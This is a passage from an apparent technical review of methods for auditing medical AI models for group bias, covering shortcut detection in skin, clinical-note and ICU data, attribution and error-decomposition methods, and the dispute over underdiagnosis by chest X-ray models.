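| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick scale) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Height, width and year, the three attributes at the top, describe how the image was made, and an audit limited to age, sex and race would have missed them. The team resized all images to the same dimensions before the analysis, so the network couldn't read the height directly. The paper suggests that these attributes stand in for the type of camera or the clinic, both of which leave other traces in the picture.

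Their utility is small in absolute terms. In the two-clinic example, a utility of 0.05 would correspond to about 63% malignant lesions in one clinic and 37% in the other. But the calibration gave a worst-case AUROC loss of about 0.2, which would turn a very good classifier into a mediocre one.

The scores alone don't show which attributes are shortcuts. Age has more than ten times the utility of sex, but age is a real risk factor for melanoma that a dermatologist would also consider. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which attributes a model may use.

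The zero for skin colour means that the proportion of malignant lesions hardly varied with recorded skin colour, so skin colour would be little help to a model in guessing the diagnosis. The model could still work less well on some skin colours than on others. In a dataset with 9,800 images of light skin and 200 of dark skin, with 20% malignant in each group, the utility of skin colour is exactly zero, yet the training data contains 1,960 cancers on light skin and only 40 on dark skin. Any resulting disparity would come from sampling, which utility doesn't measure. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a 2024 review, reports that algorithms trained mostly on fair skin did significantly worse on darker skin.

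The team excluded every image with a missing attribute, and the 2025 paper doesn't report how many remained. Skin colour is often missing. According to *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), only three of 35 public datasets explicitly included skin tone, and the ISIC archive has no systematic record of it. If clinics that record skin colour differ from those that don't, the scores, including the zero, may not hold for the full dataset.

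Pavlak and colleagues got a different result for skin colour in HAM10000, an older collection that forms part of ISIC 2019. They analysed 7,387 images from two sites and ranked data source as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink markings. So an attribute that scores low in one dataset may score high in another, even when the two overlap. The ranking also depends on the available metadata. The HAM10000 audit could include rulers because there was a record of which images contained them, but the list of attributes for ISIC 2019 didn't include rulers.

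### Doctors' notes

The second application used medical notes from Johns Hopkins that Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023) had collected for *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, a study of how doctors write about patients. They searched the notes for keywords such as "claims" and "refuses", and annotators labelled 5,201 passages, each containing a keyword and up to ten words on either side. The word "claims" casts doubt on a patient in "claims to see a therapist" but not in a note about insurance claims. The three classification tasks covered a patient's credibility or obstinacy, compliance with medical advice, and appearance or demeanor.

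G-AUDIT compared race, sex and clinical specialty. Specialty had higher utility than race or sex in the compliance and appearance tasks. In the credibility task, all three had low utility, but sex was more detectable there than any other attribute in any task.

This agrees with what Harrigian and colleagues had found in trained models. They tried to recover each patient's race and sex from the models' internal representations of the keywords. After they replaced gendered words with neutral ones, they could do no better than a guess based on the specialty, the keyword and the label, except when predicting sex in the credibility task. There they scored 0.59 on F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), compared with 0.54 for the best such guess. With the gendered words left in, they scored 0.76, possibly because phrases like "she claims" put the pronoun right next to the keyword.

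The result for specialty doesn't rule out racial bias. About 95% of the pediatric patients in this dataset were Black, and all the obstetrics and gynecology patients were female. As the G-AUDIT paper acknowledges, a model that learned to expect stigmatizing language in pediatric notes would make different errors for Black and white patients even without using race. An auditor would have to compare error rates by race both overall and within each specialty, which would be difficult in pediatrics because so few of the patients aren't Black.

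### Intensive-care records

The third dataset contained 34,386 patient records from MIMIC-III. The task was to predict death from measurements taken in the first 24 hours of intensive care, and the attributes included ethnicity, insurance, treatments and whether particular measurements were missing. A large proportion of the most detectable attributes were for missing measurements. Some treatments were also highly detectable, including ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. The calibration gave worst-case losses of up to 0.2 in AUROC for some attributes.

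Detectability is less informative here than for images. The dataset marked a missing temperature with a negative number, for example, so any model could spot it. The reason the value is missing matters more. If staff skipped a test because the patient looked well, the missing value is a real clue to the patient's condition. But hospitals have different rules for ordering tests, and a model that relies on one hospital's rules may fail at another. If staff order fewer tests for some groups of patients, the meaning of a missing value will also differ between groups.

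### From a risk to a disparity

A high G-AUDIT rank is a reason to test a model, but it doesn't show that any trained model uses the attribute. In the intensive-care data, more detectable attributes were also easier to recover from the internals of a trained mortality model, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.92 depending on the type of attribute predictor. But a model can encode an attribute without using it, so checking whether it does use it requires further tests on the trained model. Combining several tests may help avoid false alarms. In simulations with no planted shortcut, *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) found that three of 12 detection methods raised false alarms, but requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated them.

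There is good evidence that models often exploit the way hospitals collect data. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) studied 13 clinical datasets with 207,487 patients. They found that standard evaluation overestimated accuracy on outside data by 20% on average, which they attribute to such shortcuts. Ordinary test sets don't reveal the problem because they usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcuts. Auditors can run G-AUDIT on a test set to check for these shortcuts.

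Even when a model does use a shortcut, it doesn't necessarily harm one group more than another. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026), Mathias Unberath, the project's senior researcher, imagines someone using a smartphone with a model that relies on rulers and camera quality: "You have just created health disparity." That is true if some groups are more likely to depend on the phone app while others see a specialist, but if everyone uses the same app, the model may be worse for everyone.

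G-AUDIT would probably have missed the problem with the care-management score as well. It takes the label as given, and the label in that case was spending, which race would have had little utility for predicting.

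## Intensive-care death-risk models: feature attribution across groups

If G-AUDIT flags an attribute that is one of a model's inputs, feature attribution can help show whether the model uses it. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt at this with intensive-care data. The team trained five neural networks to predict death in hospital and gave them each patient's age, sex, ethnicity, marital status and insurance. They compared how heavily the networks relied on these inputs in different groups.

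The data came from an early release of MIMIC-IV. The team kept each patient's first intensive-care stay if it lasted between 12 hours and 10 days and had at least 24 hours of measurements, which left 43,005 stays. The networks used 164 features from the first 24 hours. Most were laboratory values, vital signs and other entries in the hospital record, while 33 recorded other illnesses and nine described the patient or the admission. Overall AUROC ranged from 0.90 for AutoInt, which used only summaries of the 24 hours, to 0.955 for IMV-LSTM, which processed the data hour by hour.

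### Remove and retrain

Attribution methods often disagree, and nobody knows the true importance of each feature in a hospital record. The team therefore compared a dozen methods with a test called remove-and-retrain:

1. An attribution method ranks all the inputs for each patient.
2. The researchers replace the top 10% with uninformative values (here each feature's average), in both the training and the test data.
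3. They train the network again on the altered data and measure its performance.
4. They repeat this with the top 20%, 30% and so on, up to 100%.

Performance falls faster when the ranking is better. Without retraining, a network might fail simply because it had never seen records with so many values replaced. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, roughly the average AUROC across removal levels, so a lower number means a better ranking.

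| Ranking method | AutoInt | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.842 | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Best gradient method | not applicable | 0.892 | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.851 |
| ArchDetect | 0.696 | 0.774 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.805 |

ArchDetect did best on all five networks. Gradient methods, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, were little better than a random order on the TCN, a network that applies sliding filters across the hours. Shapley values, a popular method, were estimated from a sample of feature orders. They scored within 0.003 of a random order on four networks and worse than random on AutoInt.

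ArchDetect starts from a baseline input *x*′, changes one feature to the patient's value and measures how the network's output *M* responds:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{M(x_i, x'_{-i}) - M(x')}{x_i - x'_i}\right)^2$$

Here $x'_{-i}$ means that every feature except *i* stays at its baseline value. The team used a baseline of all zeros for ArchDetect, but random numbers between 0 and 1 for most other methods that needed a baseline. Some of ArchDetect's advantage may therefore come from this difference in baselines.

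Remove-and-retrain also doesn't always show which inputs the original network used. If two inputs carry the same information, such as blood pressure at 3 p.m. and at 4 p.m., deleting one hardly affects the retrained network, even if the original network relied on it completely. The test shows which inputs contain information that is hard to replace.

ArchDetect's rankings made some medical sense. The standard intensive-care severity scores use 37 of the features, and 26 of these were among the 50 most important for at least one network. Several demographic features were too, so the team then examined fairness.

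### Performance by group

Averaged over the five networks, AUROC differed by at most 0.08 between groups defined by the same attribute, and by at most 0.11 among patients with blood or metastatic cancer. Some individual networks had much larger gaps. AutoInt had an AUROC of 0.795 for cancer patients overall but 0.546, barely better than guessing, for the smallest group of them. That group may have included very few deaths, so the estimate is probably imprecise. IMV-LSTM's lowest AUROC for any group of cancer patients was 0.845.

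Groups with higher death rates had lower AUROC, with a correlation of −0.922. For example, the networks ranked patients under 55 more accurately than older ones. This may be because very sick patients resemble each other more, which makes it harder to tell who will die. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the groups aren't independent. Every patient appears once under each of the five attributes, and older patients and patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65, are largely the same people.

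AUROC may also be the wrong measure for this kind of model. Roy and colleagues argue that calibration should come first for death-risk scores, because doctors use the probability itself when they allocate care or discuss treatment goals with families. A model could overestimate one group's risk without any loss of AUROC, and doctors might limit that group's care as a result.

It isn't clear whether the networks were fair. The abstract of the study's first version, *MIMIC-IF* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2021), described them as "generally fair". The 2022 abstract reports unfairness instead, although the main text still calls the networks fair in general. The abstract bases the claim of unfairness on unequal treatment in the data, where Black patients received mechanical ventilation less often and for less time, and on the finding that the networks relied on race unequally. The evidence for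 that finding comes entirely from attributions.

### Importance by group

To compare groups, Meng and colleagues defined group feature importance as the average attribution of a feature within a group:

$$g_{i,A} = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{j=1}^{N_A} \phi_i^{\,j}$$

Here $N_A$ is the number of patients in group *A*, and $\phi_i^{\,j}$ is the importance of feature *i* for patient *j*. The team ignored the sign of the attributions, so the result measures how strongly a feature affects predictions but not whether it raises or lowers them. Because each method has its own scale, they then ranked the 164 features within each method.

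Age ranked highest for patients aged 78 and over, sex ranked higher for men than for women, and ethnicity ranked highest for white patients. The age result is unsurprising, since old age is a strong predictor of death. The team had no explanation for the ethnicity result and left the question to future causal research. Because ranks are relative, ethnicity could rank higher for white patients just because other features mattered less for them.

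The team also checked whether the networks' performance differed more between groups for the attributes they relied on most. They compared the importance of each of the five attributes with the lowest AUROC among its groups. They expected more important attributes to have a lower minimum AUROC, but found this with only two methods, DeepLift and DeepLiftShap. With these methods, age was the most important attribute and had the largest differences in performance, while ethnicity and sex were the least important.

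This is weak evidence that attributions can reveal unequal performance. The team compared only five attributes and tried about a dozen methods and three measures of fairness, so a trend or two could appear by chance. DeepLiftShap extends DeepLift, so their results aren't independent. ArchDetect, the best method in the remove-and-retrain test, showed no clear link.

### Category codes and baselines

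The ethnicity pattern could come from how the team converted ethnic groups into the numbers a network needs as input. The paper doesn't explain how the team did this.

Suppose the ethnic groups were numbered alphabetically, with Asian as 0, Black as 1, Hispanic as 2, other as 3 and white as 4, and the network adds 0.1 percentage points of risk for each step. Many attribution methods measure a feature's contribution as the change in output between the baseline and the patient's value. With a baseline of zero, ethnicity contributes 0 points for an Asian patient and 0.4 points for a white patient, only because "white" comes last alphabetically. Alphabetical numbering would also make female 0 and male 1, which fits the result for sex.

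The baseline matters even without such a numbering. Suppose the only ethnicity input is a column with 1 for white patients and 0 for everyone else, the network adds one point of risk for a 1, and 70% of patients are white. With a baseline of 0, ethnicity contributes one point for white patients and nothing for others. If the baseline is the average patient, whose value is 0.7, ethnicity contributes 0.3 points for white patients and −0.7 for others. Ethnicity now appears more important for patients who aren't white than for white patients, although the network hasn't changed.

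There is some evidence against this explanation. Meng and colleagues report similar patterns across networks and attribution methods, and some of these methods don't multiply by the distance from the baseline. In the alphabetical example, a simple gradient would be the same for all five groups. But the networks are more complex than the example, so only repeating the analysis with other codes and baselines would settle the question.

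The way data are coded can have a large effect on SHAP's explanations. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained models on census data to predict income and public health insurance. When they grouped ages into ranges and retrained the models, age moved by as much as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. In another test, they kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to SHAP. Putting Black and white people in a single category reduced the importance of race for predicting insurance almost to zero, although 98% of the explanations still matched the model's original decision. A developer could use this to hide a model's reliance on race, so an auditor needs to see both the finished model and how the developer prepared the data.

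### Splitting the error gap into noise, bias and variance

Attributions describe how a model uses its inputs, but auditors also want to know why it makes more errors for one group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, answer this by splitting the gap in errors into three parts:

- Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available features.
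- Bias is the error of the model's typical prediction, averaged over many possible training sets, compared with the best possible one. This is the statistical meaning of the word and has nothing to do with prejudice.
- Variance is the error that arises because a model trained on one sample of patients differs from a model trained on another.

For group *a*, the expected error is the sum of these parts, and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is the sum of the differences:

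$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a$$

$$\Gamma = \left|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\right|$$

In an invented example, 30% of patients die in both group A and group B. Group A's records separate patients with a 10% risk from an equal number with a 50% risk. Group B's records don't distinguish between patients, so the best possible prediction for each of them is 30%. The error is the squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival).

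The noise for a patient with true risk *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). It averages 0.17 in group A (0.09 for half the patients and 0.25 for the other half) and 0.21 in group B. The model is right on average in group A but typically predicts 40% in group B, which adds a bias of 0.10² = 0.01. Retraining on new samples shifts predictions by about 10 percentage points in group A and 20 in the smaller group B, so the variances are 0.10² = 0.01 and 0.20² = 0.04.

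| Part | Group A | Group B | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | Record more about each patient |
| Bias | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Collect more patients, especially from group B |
| Total error | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.08 | |

Data from more patients would remove at most 0.03 of the 0.08 gap. Half of the gap comes from noise, and no choice of model can remove that part without making predictions worse for group A. Chen and colleagues prove in general that if noise differs between groups, a model can have equal errors only if it gets more information or someone accepts more bias or variance. They consider it hard to justify, in medicine, making predictions worse for one group of patients, and recommend investing in better data first.

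In practice, auditors can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise and bias are much harder to separate. The team's workaround is to train on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{error}_a(n) = \alpha_a n^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a$$

Here *n* is the number of training patients, and the floor $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If the floors differ between groups, adding more patients of the same kind won't be enough to close the gap in error.

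A logistic regression on word frequencies predicted death from the notes of 25,879 adults in MIMIC-III who had spent more than 48 hours in intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.81. White patients made up 71% of the sample but didn't have the lowest error. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates although their death rates were almost the same (10.3% and 10.9%), so death rates alone can't explain the unequal performance. Some of the gaps narrowed with more training data.

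The team also grouped the notes by topic to find the largest gaps. Error rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups among cancer patients, and from 0.05 to 0.20 among heart patients. A hospital can use these gaps to decide where to start collecting more data. But the method doesn't correct for bias in the labels. If one group's outcomes contain more random recording errors, the method counts them as noise, and measuring more about the patients won't fix them.

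### Different patients or different outcomes

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, ask whether a model does worse in a new population because the patients are different or because similar patients have different outcomes. They divide the data into baseline variables *W*, such as age and sex, other features *Z*, such as diagnoses, and the outcome *Y*. They then swap the original population for the new one in three steps:

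$$\Lambda = \underbrace{(E_{100} - E_{000})}_{\text{baseline variables}} + \underbrace{(E_{110} - E_{100})}_{\text{other features}} + \underbrace{(E_{111} - E_{110})}_{\text{outcomes}}$$

*E* is the model's average error, and its three indices stand for *W*, *Z* and *Y*, with 0 for the original population and 1 for the new one. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients without kidney disease and 30% of patients with it. If 20% of the original population has kidney disease, the error rate is 14%. In a new population with the same ages and sexes but 70% kidney disease, the error rate would be 24%. If the actual error rate there is 29%, 10 points of the increase come from the change in diagnoses and 5 from a different relation between diagnoses and outcomes.

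The method then uses Shapley values to divide the second and third parts among individual features. For the diagnoses, the value of a set of features *s* is

$$v(s) = 1 - \frac{E\left[(\Delta_s - \Delta)^2\right]}{E\left[\Delta^2\right]}$$

where Δ is the change in error among patients with the same baseline variables when the diagnoses shift, and $\Delta_s$ is the change that a shift starting only in *s* would produce. A value of 1 means that *s* fully explains where the model got worse. These Shapley values divide up a change in performance, unlike those for the care-management score, which divided up a difference in predictions.

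The medical test case was a model that predicted whether patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% in the general patient population but 53% in patients with heart failure, mostly because the patients were different. A simple comparison of averages would have flagged nearly every feature, but the decomposition pointed mainly to two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

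An auditor could compare groups defined by race or insurance in the same way. The method needs comparable patients in both groups but not a complete causal diagram. It gives confidence intervals, though in this case they were too wide to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more. The method alone can't show whether a difference in outcomes is real, because differences in how hospitals define or record an outcome would look the same.

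### Fairness constraints and explanations

Once auditors have found a gap between groups, developers may retrain the model under a fairness constraint, which can also change its explanations. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) studied this with data on urinary tract infections in young children, bleeding in patients on blood thinners, and reoffending. They trained four types of model with and without a constraint that pushes sensitivity and false positive rates toward being equal for Black and non-Black people. They ranked the features in each model by mean absolute Shapley value and compared the rankings with and without the constraint.

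In the infection data, the constraint reduced the largest gap in error rates from 0.29–0.54 to 0.03–0.16, depending on the model. For the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the rank correlation between the old and new feature rankings was 0.96 for Black children and 0.86 for the others. With seven features, 0.96 means that two neighbouring features swapped places, and 0.86 would result from swapping two features that were two places apart. The neural network's rankings changed much more, with correlations of 0.57 for Black children and 0.75 for the others. But its sensitivity fell from 0.53 to 0.01, so it had narrowed the gap by missing almost every infection, which left its explanations of little interest.

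The paper overstates some of these changes. It tests the hypothesis that the old and new rankings are unrelated, and treats a failure to reject that hypothesis as a significant difference. With only seven features, even very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.89, fail the strictest version of the test. In the bleeding data, with 210 features, all the correlations were between 0.76 and 0.96. The comparison also doesn't show how much retraining the model without a constraint would change the rankings. Still, auditors should recalculate attributions for each group separately after any fairness correction.

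### Stress-testing the audit itself

Roy and colleagues tested whole audits on synthetic patients, for whom they knew the cause of every disparity. Their pipeline, KAISEN, measures gaps between groups, identifies their causes, corrects the gaps and monitors for new ones. They ran it on 16 simulated diseases with 12,000 patients each and compared groups on 15 attributes, including race, income and insurance.

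The size of a gap did not reliably predict whether the audit could detect it. Error rates differed by an average of 0.27 between racial groups, but the gap was significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases because the smallest racial group had about nine sick patients. A gap of 0.19 linked to food security was significant for all 16. For age, the measured gap was 0.11, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps above 0.33. The team recommends reporting this detection limit next to every result.

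Correcting one measure often failed to improve another. Recalibrating the scores separately for each insurance group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but reduced the gap in error rates in only 19. A hospital that checked only calibration might wrongly assume the gap in error rates had narrowed too.

Monitoring was unreliable too. An alarm for growing disparities detected 40 of 48 planted changes and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm threshold that works in one hospital may therefore not work in another.

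The diagnostic step distinguishes reliance on misleading proxies from biased labels. It replaces the disadvantaged group's proxy features with typical values from a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. It also measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes in that group compared with everyone else. A large change in predictions suggests that the model relies on misleading proxies, while a large disagreement with the outcomes suggests that the labels are biased.

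The diagnostic can name only one cause, so when both were present, it attributed the disparity to the model in 21 of 48 runs and to the labels in 27. With the wrong proxies, it found no material disparity in 36 of 48 runs and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, although the model was the cause in all of them. An auditor who followed those 12 results would have corrected the labels and left the model unchanged.

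The diagnostic scored perfectly in the controlled cases, with one cause at a time and the right proxies. Even that score depended on comparing both measurements with those from a matching set of patients with the same disease but no planted disparity. The simulation can produce such a set, but a hospital has only its own patients, and their records already include any bias in their care.

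## Chest X-ray models: why they miss more disease in some groups

Most public chest X-ray datasets get their labels from software that reads the radiologists' reports, so anything the radiologists missed is missing from the labels too. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on such labels and found that the networks classified sick patients as healthy more often among Black patients, women, young people and several other groups. Researchers still disagree about the reason.

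### False "no finding" results

The team used MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 X-rays from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), as well as all three combined. On each they trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, to predict the disease labels and an extra label, "no finding", which applies when none of the disease labels is positive. They defined the underdiagnosis rate of a group *g* as

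$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 0,\, g)$$

Here $\hat Y = 1$ means that the network predicts "no finding", and *Y* = 0 means that the image is labeled with at least one disease. The paper calls this a false positive rate because "no finding" is its positive class, so the rate is the share of sick patients whom the network misses. The team used a single threshold for all patients.

In MIMIC-CXR, the only dataset with race and insurance data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and those on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was higher for Hispanic women than for white women, and highest for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. In CheXpert, women and patients aged 20 to 40 had the highest rates. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the test set had only 37 relevant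 images for the over-80s, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the networks leaned towards calling these patients healthy, rather than making more errors of every kind. Some of the same groups did better on another measure. Among patients the network called healthy, a smaller share of the women than of the men were actually sick, and a smaller share of the young than of the old. Few young patients are sick, so a "no finding" result is usually right for them, even if the network misses many of the sick ones.

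The paper's confidence intervals come from five training runs tested on the same patients, so they don't include the uncertainty from the limited sample of patients. The paper also describes the result as bias amplification, but showing that would have required comparing how often the network predicted "no finding" in each group with how often that group's X-rays were labeled "no finding".

### The dispute over the cause

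Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, objected that the groups differ in ways that would produce such gaps even with correct labels. In CheXpert, 7% of white women over 40 are labeled "no finding", compared with 9% of Asian and Black women over 40. Under 40, the figures are 15% for white, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black women. A network that can estimate age from an X-ray may learn that young patients are more often healthy and give their ambiguous images lower disease scores. If the same threshold is used for everyone, it will then miss more disease in young patients. The same could happen with race, which networks can recognize from chest X-rays, as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* showed.

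The remedy depends on why a model misses more disease in one group. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that developers can correct for differences in age or disease rates by resampling the data, reweighting the training or adjusting thresholds. If doctors have missed more disease in one group, images that look the same are labelled differently in different groups, and the most effective remedy is to relabel the images.

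Their other main objection is that the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. Suppose a group has 100 sick patients and doctors recorded 20 of them as healthy. A network that copies the doctors matches every label, so it appears faultless in an audit. A network that correctly detects all 100 is charged with 20 false alarms, so the biased network scores better. But Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms and more missed disease in under-served groups. Mislabelled test data could have hidden some underdiagnosis, but it doesn't explain the gap they measured.

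Bernhardt and colleagues also question the labelling software, whose "no finding" labels had an F1 score of only 0.76 against radiologists' labels. They don't claim that the networks were fair. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, 2022) argued in the same journal that researchers must account for confounding factors before attributing a gap to group membership. According to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, the original team accepted several of the criticisms, including those about disease rates, biased training data and the labelling software, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using the models on patients.

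*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* offers direct evidence that the mix of patients in a test set affects differences in error rates between groups. It tested a DenseNet-121 on the original CheXpert test set and on a version resampled to correct for differences in race, age and disease rates. Error rates for Black patients on "no finding" were shifted relative to other groups in the original set, but this shift disappeared after resampling. Resampling also shrank the shifts considerably in MIMIC-CXR. Some smaller shifts remained in CheXpert for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), so the mix of patients may not explain all of the differences.

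The labelling software can't be the whole explanation either. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, which learned by matching X-rays to the text of their reports, without disease labels. In MIMIC-CXR it still underdiagnosed women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 more often than others. Underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. CheXzero could still have learned the radiologists' omissions from the reports.

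Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The model's gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists' for the three conditions shown in the main comparison. The paper reports *p*-values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is far too small for a rank test on 666 images. These values probably reflect how many times the team resampled the data, so they are a poor guide to how certain the result is.

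### How the X-rays were taken

A patient who can stand usually gets a posteroanterior X-ray, in which the beam passes from back to front. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, and the beam then passes from front to back (an anteroposterior view), which makes the heart look larger. Exposure settings vary as well. If one group gets more bedside X-rays than another, its disease scores may differ for reasons unrelated to race.

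*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 William Lotter reduced an underdiagnosis gap between race groups by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view. This is more practical than setting thresholds by race, because a hospital always knows the view but may not know, or want to use, the patient's race. The result also suggests that part of the gap came from how staff took the X-rays. It doesn't show whether the network used the view as a shortcut or the view was just correlated with how ill the patients were.

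### Describing image sets in words

An auditor who suspects such a difference can check the view in the records, but the records won't mention everything that differs between two sets of X-rays. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, built a tool that compares two sets of images and describes the differences in words:

1. The tool draws 20 X-rays from each set, and CheXagent, a medical image-and-text model, writes a caption for each.
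2. A general language model receives the captions and images and proposes findings that are more common in set A than in set B.
3. CheXzero measures how well each proposal matches every image in the full sets.
4. The best proposals go back to the language model for another round, together with enlarged crops of the relevant regions.

The score for a proposal *c* is the difference between its average match *v* in the two sets:

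$$s_c = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} v(x,c) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} v(x,c)$$

RadDiff's top description scored 47%, with half credit for partial matches, on 57 pairs of image sets whose differences radiologists had checked. An earlier tool for ordinary photographs scored 2%. On the 13 hardest pairs, RadDiff scored 23%.

Shen and colleagues then used RadDiff to investigate how a network recognizes race. They trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, split equally among white, Asian and Black patients, and selected images that it labelled white or Asian with over 95% confidence. RadDiff associated the white set with implanted devices, such as a vascular access port with its tip at a particular point near the heart, and with abnormalities, such as a large hiatal hernia. Seven of its top ten descriptions for the Asian set emphasized normal findings, compared with none for the white set. They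 conclude that the network relies on non-biological cues and underdiagnoses Asian patients.

The evidence doesn't support the conclusion about underdiagnosis. The classifier predicted race, not disease, so it couldn't have missed a diagnosis. The team matched the image sets by age when comparing pneumonia patients who died with those who survived, but not in this comparison, so the Asian patients in the selected images may really have been healthier or younger. Selecting images by the classifier's confidence could also exaggerate the cues the classifier uses. If CheXagent misses disease in Asian patients, its captions will describe their X-rays as normal, so RadDiff may reproduce the bias it is supposed to find. RadDiff's descriptions are better treated as suggestions for further tests, such as removing the device from an image and checking whether the prediction changes.

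### Shapley values on image features

Feature attribution can also measure the influence of numbers inside the network. DenseNet-121 turns each X-ray into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, and its last layer predicts disease from them. Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025, *From Detection to Mitigation*) calculated Shapley values for these numbers on CheXpert and checked whether each number influenced the prediction of an enlarged heart in the same direction for different groups.

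Of the five most important numbers, only number 773 had the same direction in every comparison by sex, age and race. Number 950 had opposite directions in all of them. Mottez and colleagues suggest that the network uses number 950 differently depending on the patient.

But attributions can point in opposite directions for two groups even when a network treats both the same way. In the invented care-management example, past cost had a positive average attribution in one group and a negative one in the other, although the model used it the same way for both. The original network's last layer is linear, so it gives each number the same weight for all patients. If the team explained that layer, and "direction" means the sign of the average contribution, the reversals show only that the groups have different values for those numbers. The paper doesn't define direction precisely enough to tell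 whether this is the case. No one knows what number 950 represents in an X-ray either, so the result doesn't give a radiologist anything to check.

Mottez and colleagues also found an average performance gap of 8.7 percentage points between race groups, compared with 1.6 for sex and 4.1 for age. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which partly depends on how common a disease is. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are sick, and as in the colorectal cancer example, it can differ between groups even when their error rates are equal. In their data, 18.3% of the images from Black patients showed an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% for white patients. Differences in disease rates could therefore explain some of the race gap. The rates were much closer when the team looked at missed pleural effusions in women, at 15.9% for white, 15.4% for Black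 and 13.6% for Asian women.

To check the labels, the team measured how often eight radiologists disagreed with the majority opinion on the same images. The rate was 9.6% for white patients and 8.7% for Asian patients, 9.3% for men and 9.6% for women, and 8.8% for younger and 10.0% for older patients. Mottez and colleagues conclude that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps. These rates are weak evidence about label bias, because radiologists can agree with each other and still all miss the same disease. The training labels also came from software rather than these radiologists, and the comparison includes no Black patients.

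### One threshold for every group

The shared threshold could explain why Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found more missed disease and fewer false alarms in the same groups. In an invented example, every X-ray looks suspicious, doubtful or clear, and each appearance is equally informative about disease in both groups. Half of group A is sick, compared with a fifth of group B. A network that can tell the groups apart gives each patient the correct risk.

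| Appearance | Share of sick patients | Share of healthy patients | Risk in group A | Risk in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 60% | 10% | 86% | 60% |
| Doubtful | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Clear | 10% | 60% | 14% | 4% |

The network has an AUROC of 0.825 and perfectly calibrated risk estimates in both groups, but it misses more sick patients in group B. With a shared threshold of 45%, it flags suspicious and doubtful X-rays in group A, missing 10% of sick patients and wrongly flagging 40% of healthy ones. In group B it flags only suspicious X-rays, missing 40% of sick patients and wrongly flagging 10% of healthy ones. Lowering group B's threshold to 20% would make the error rates equal, but four out of five of the additional patients flagged would be healthy.

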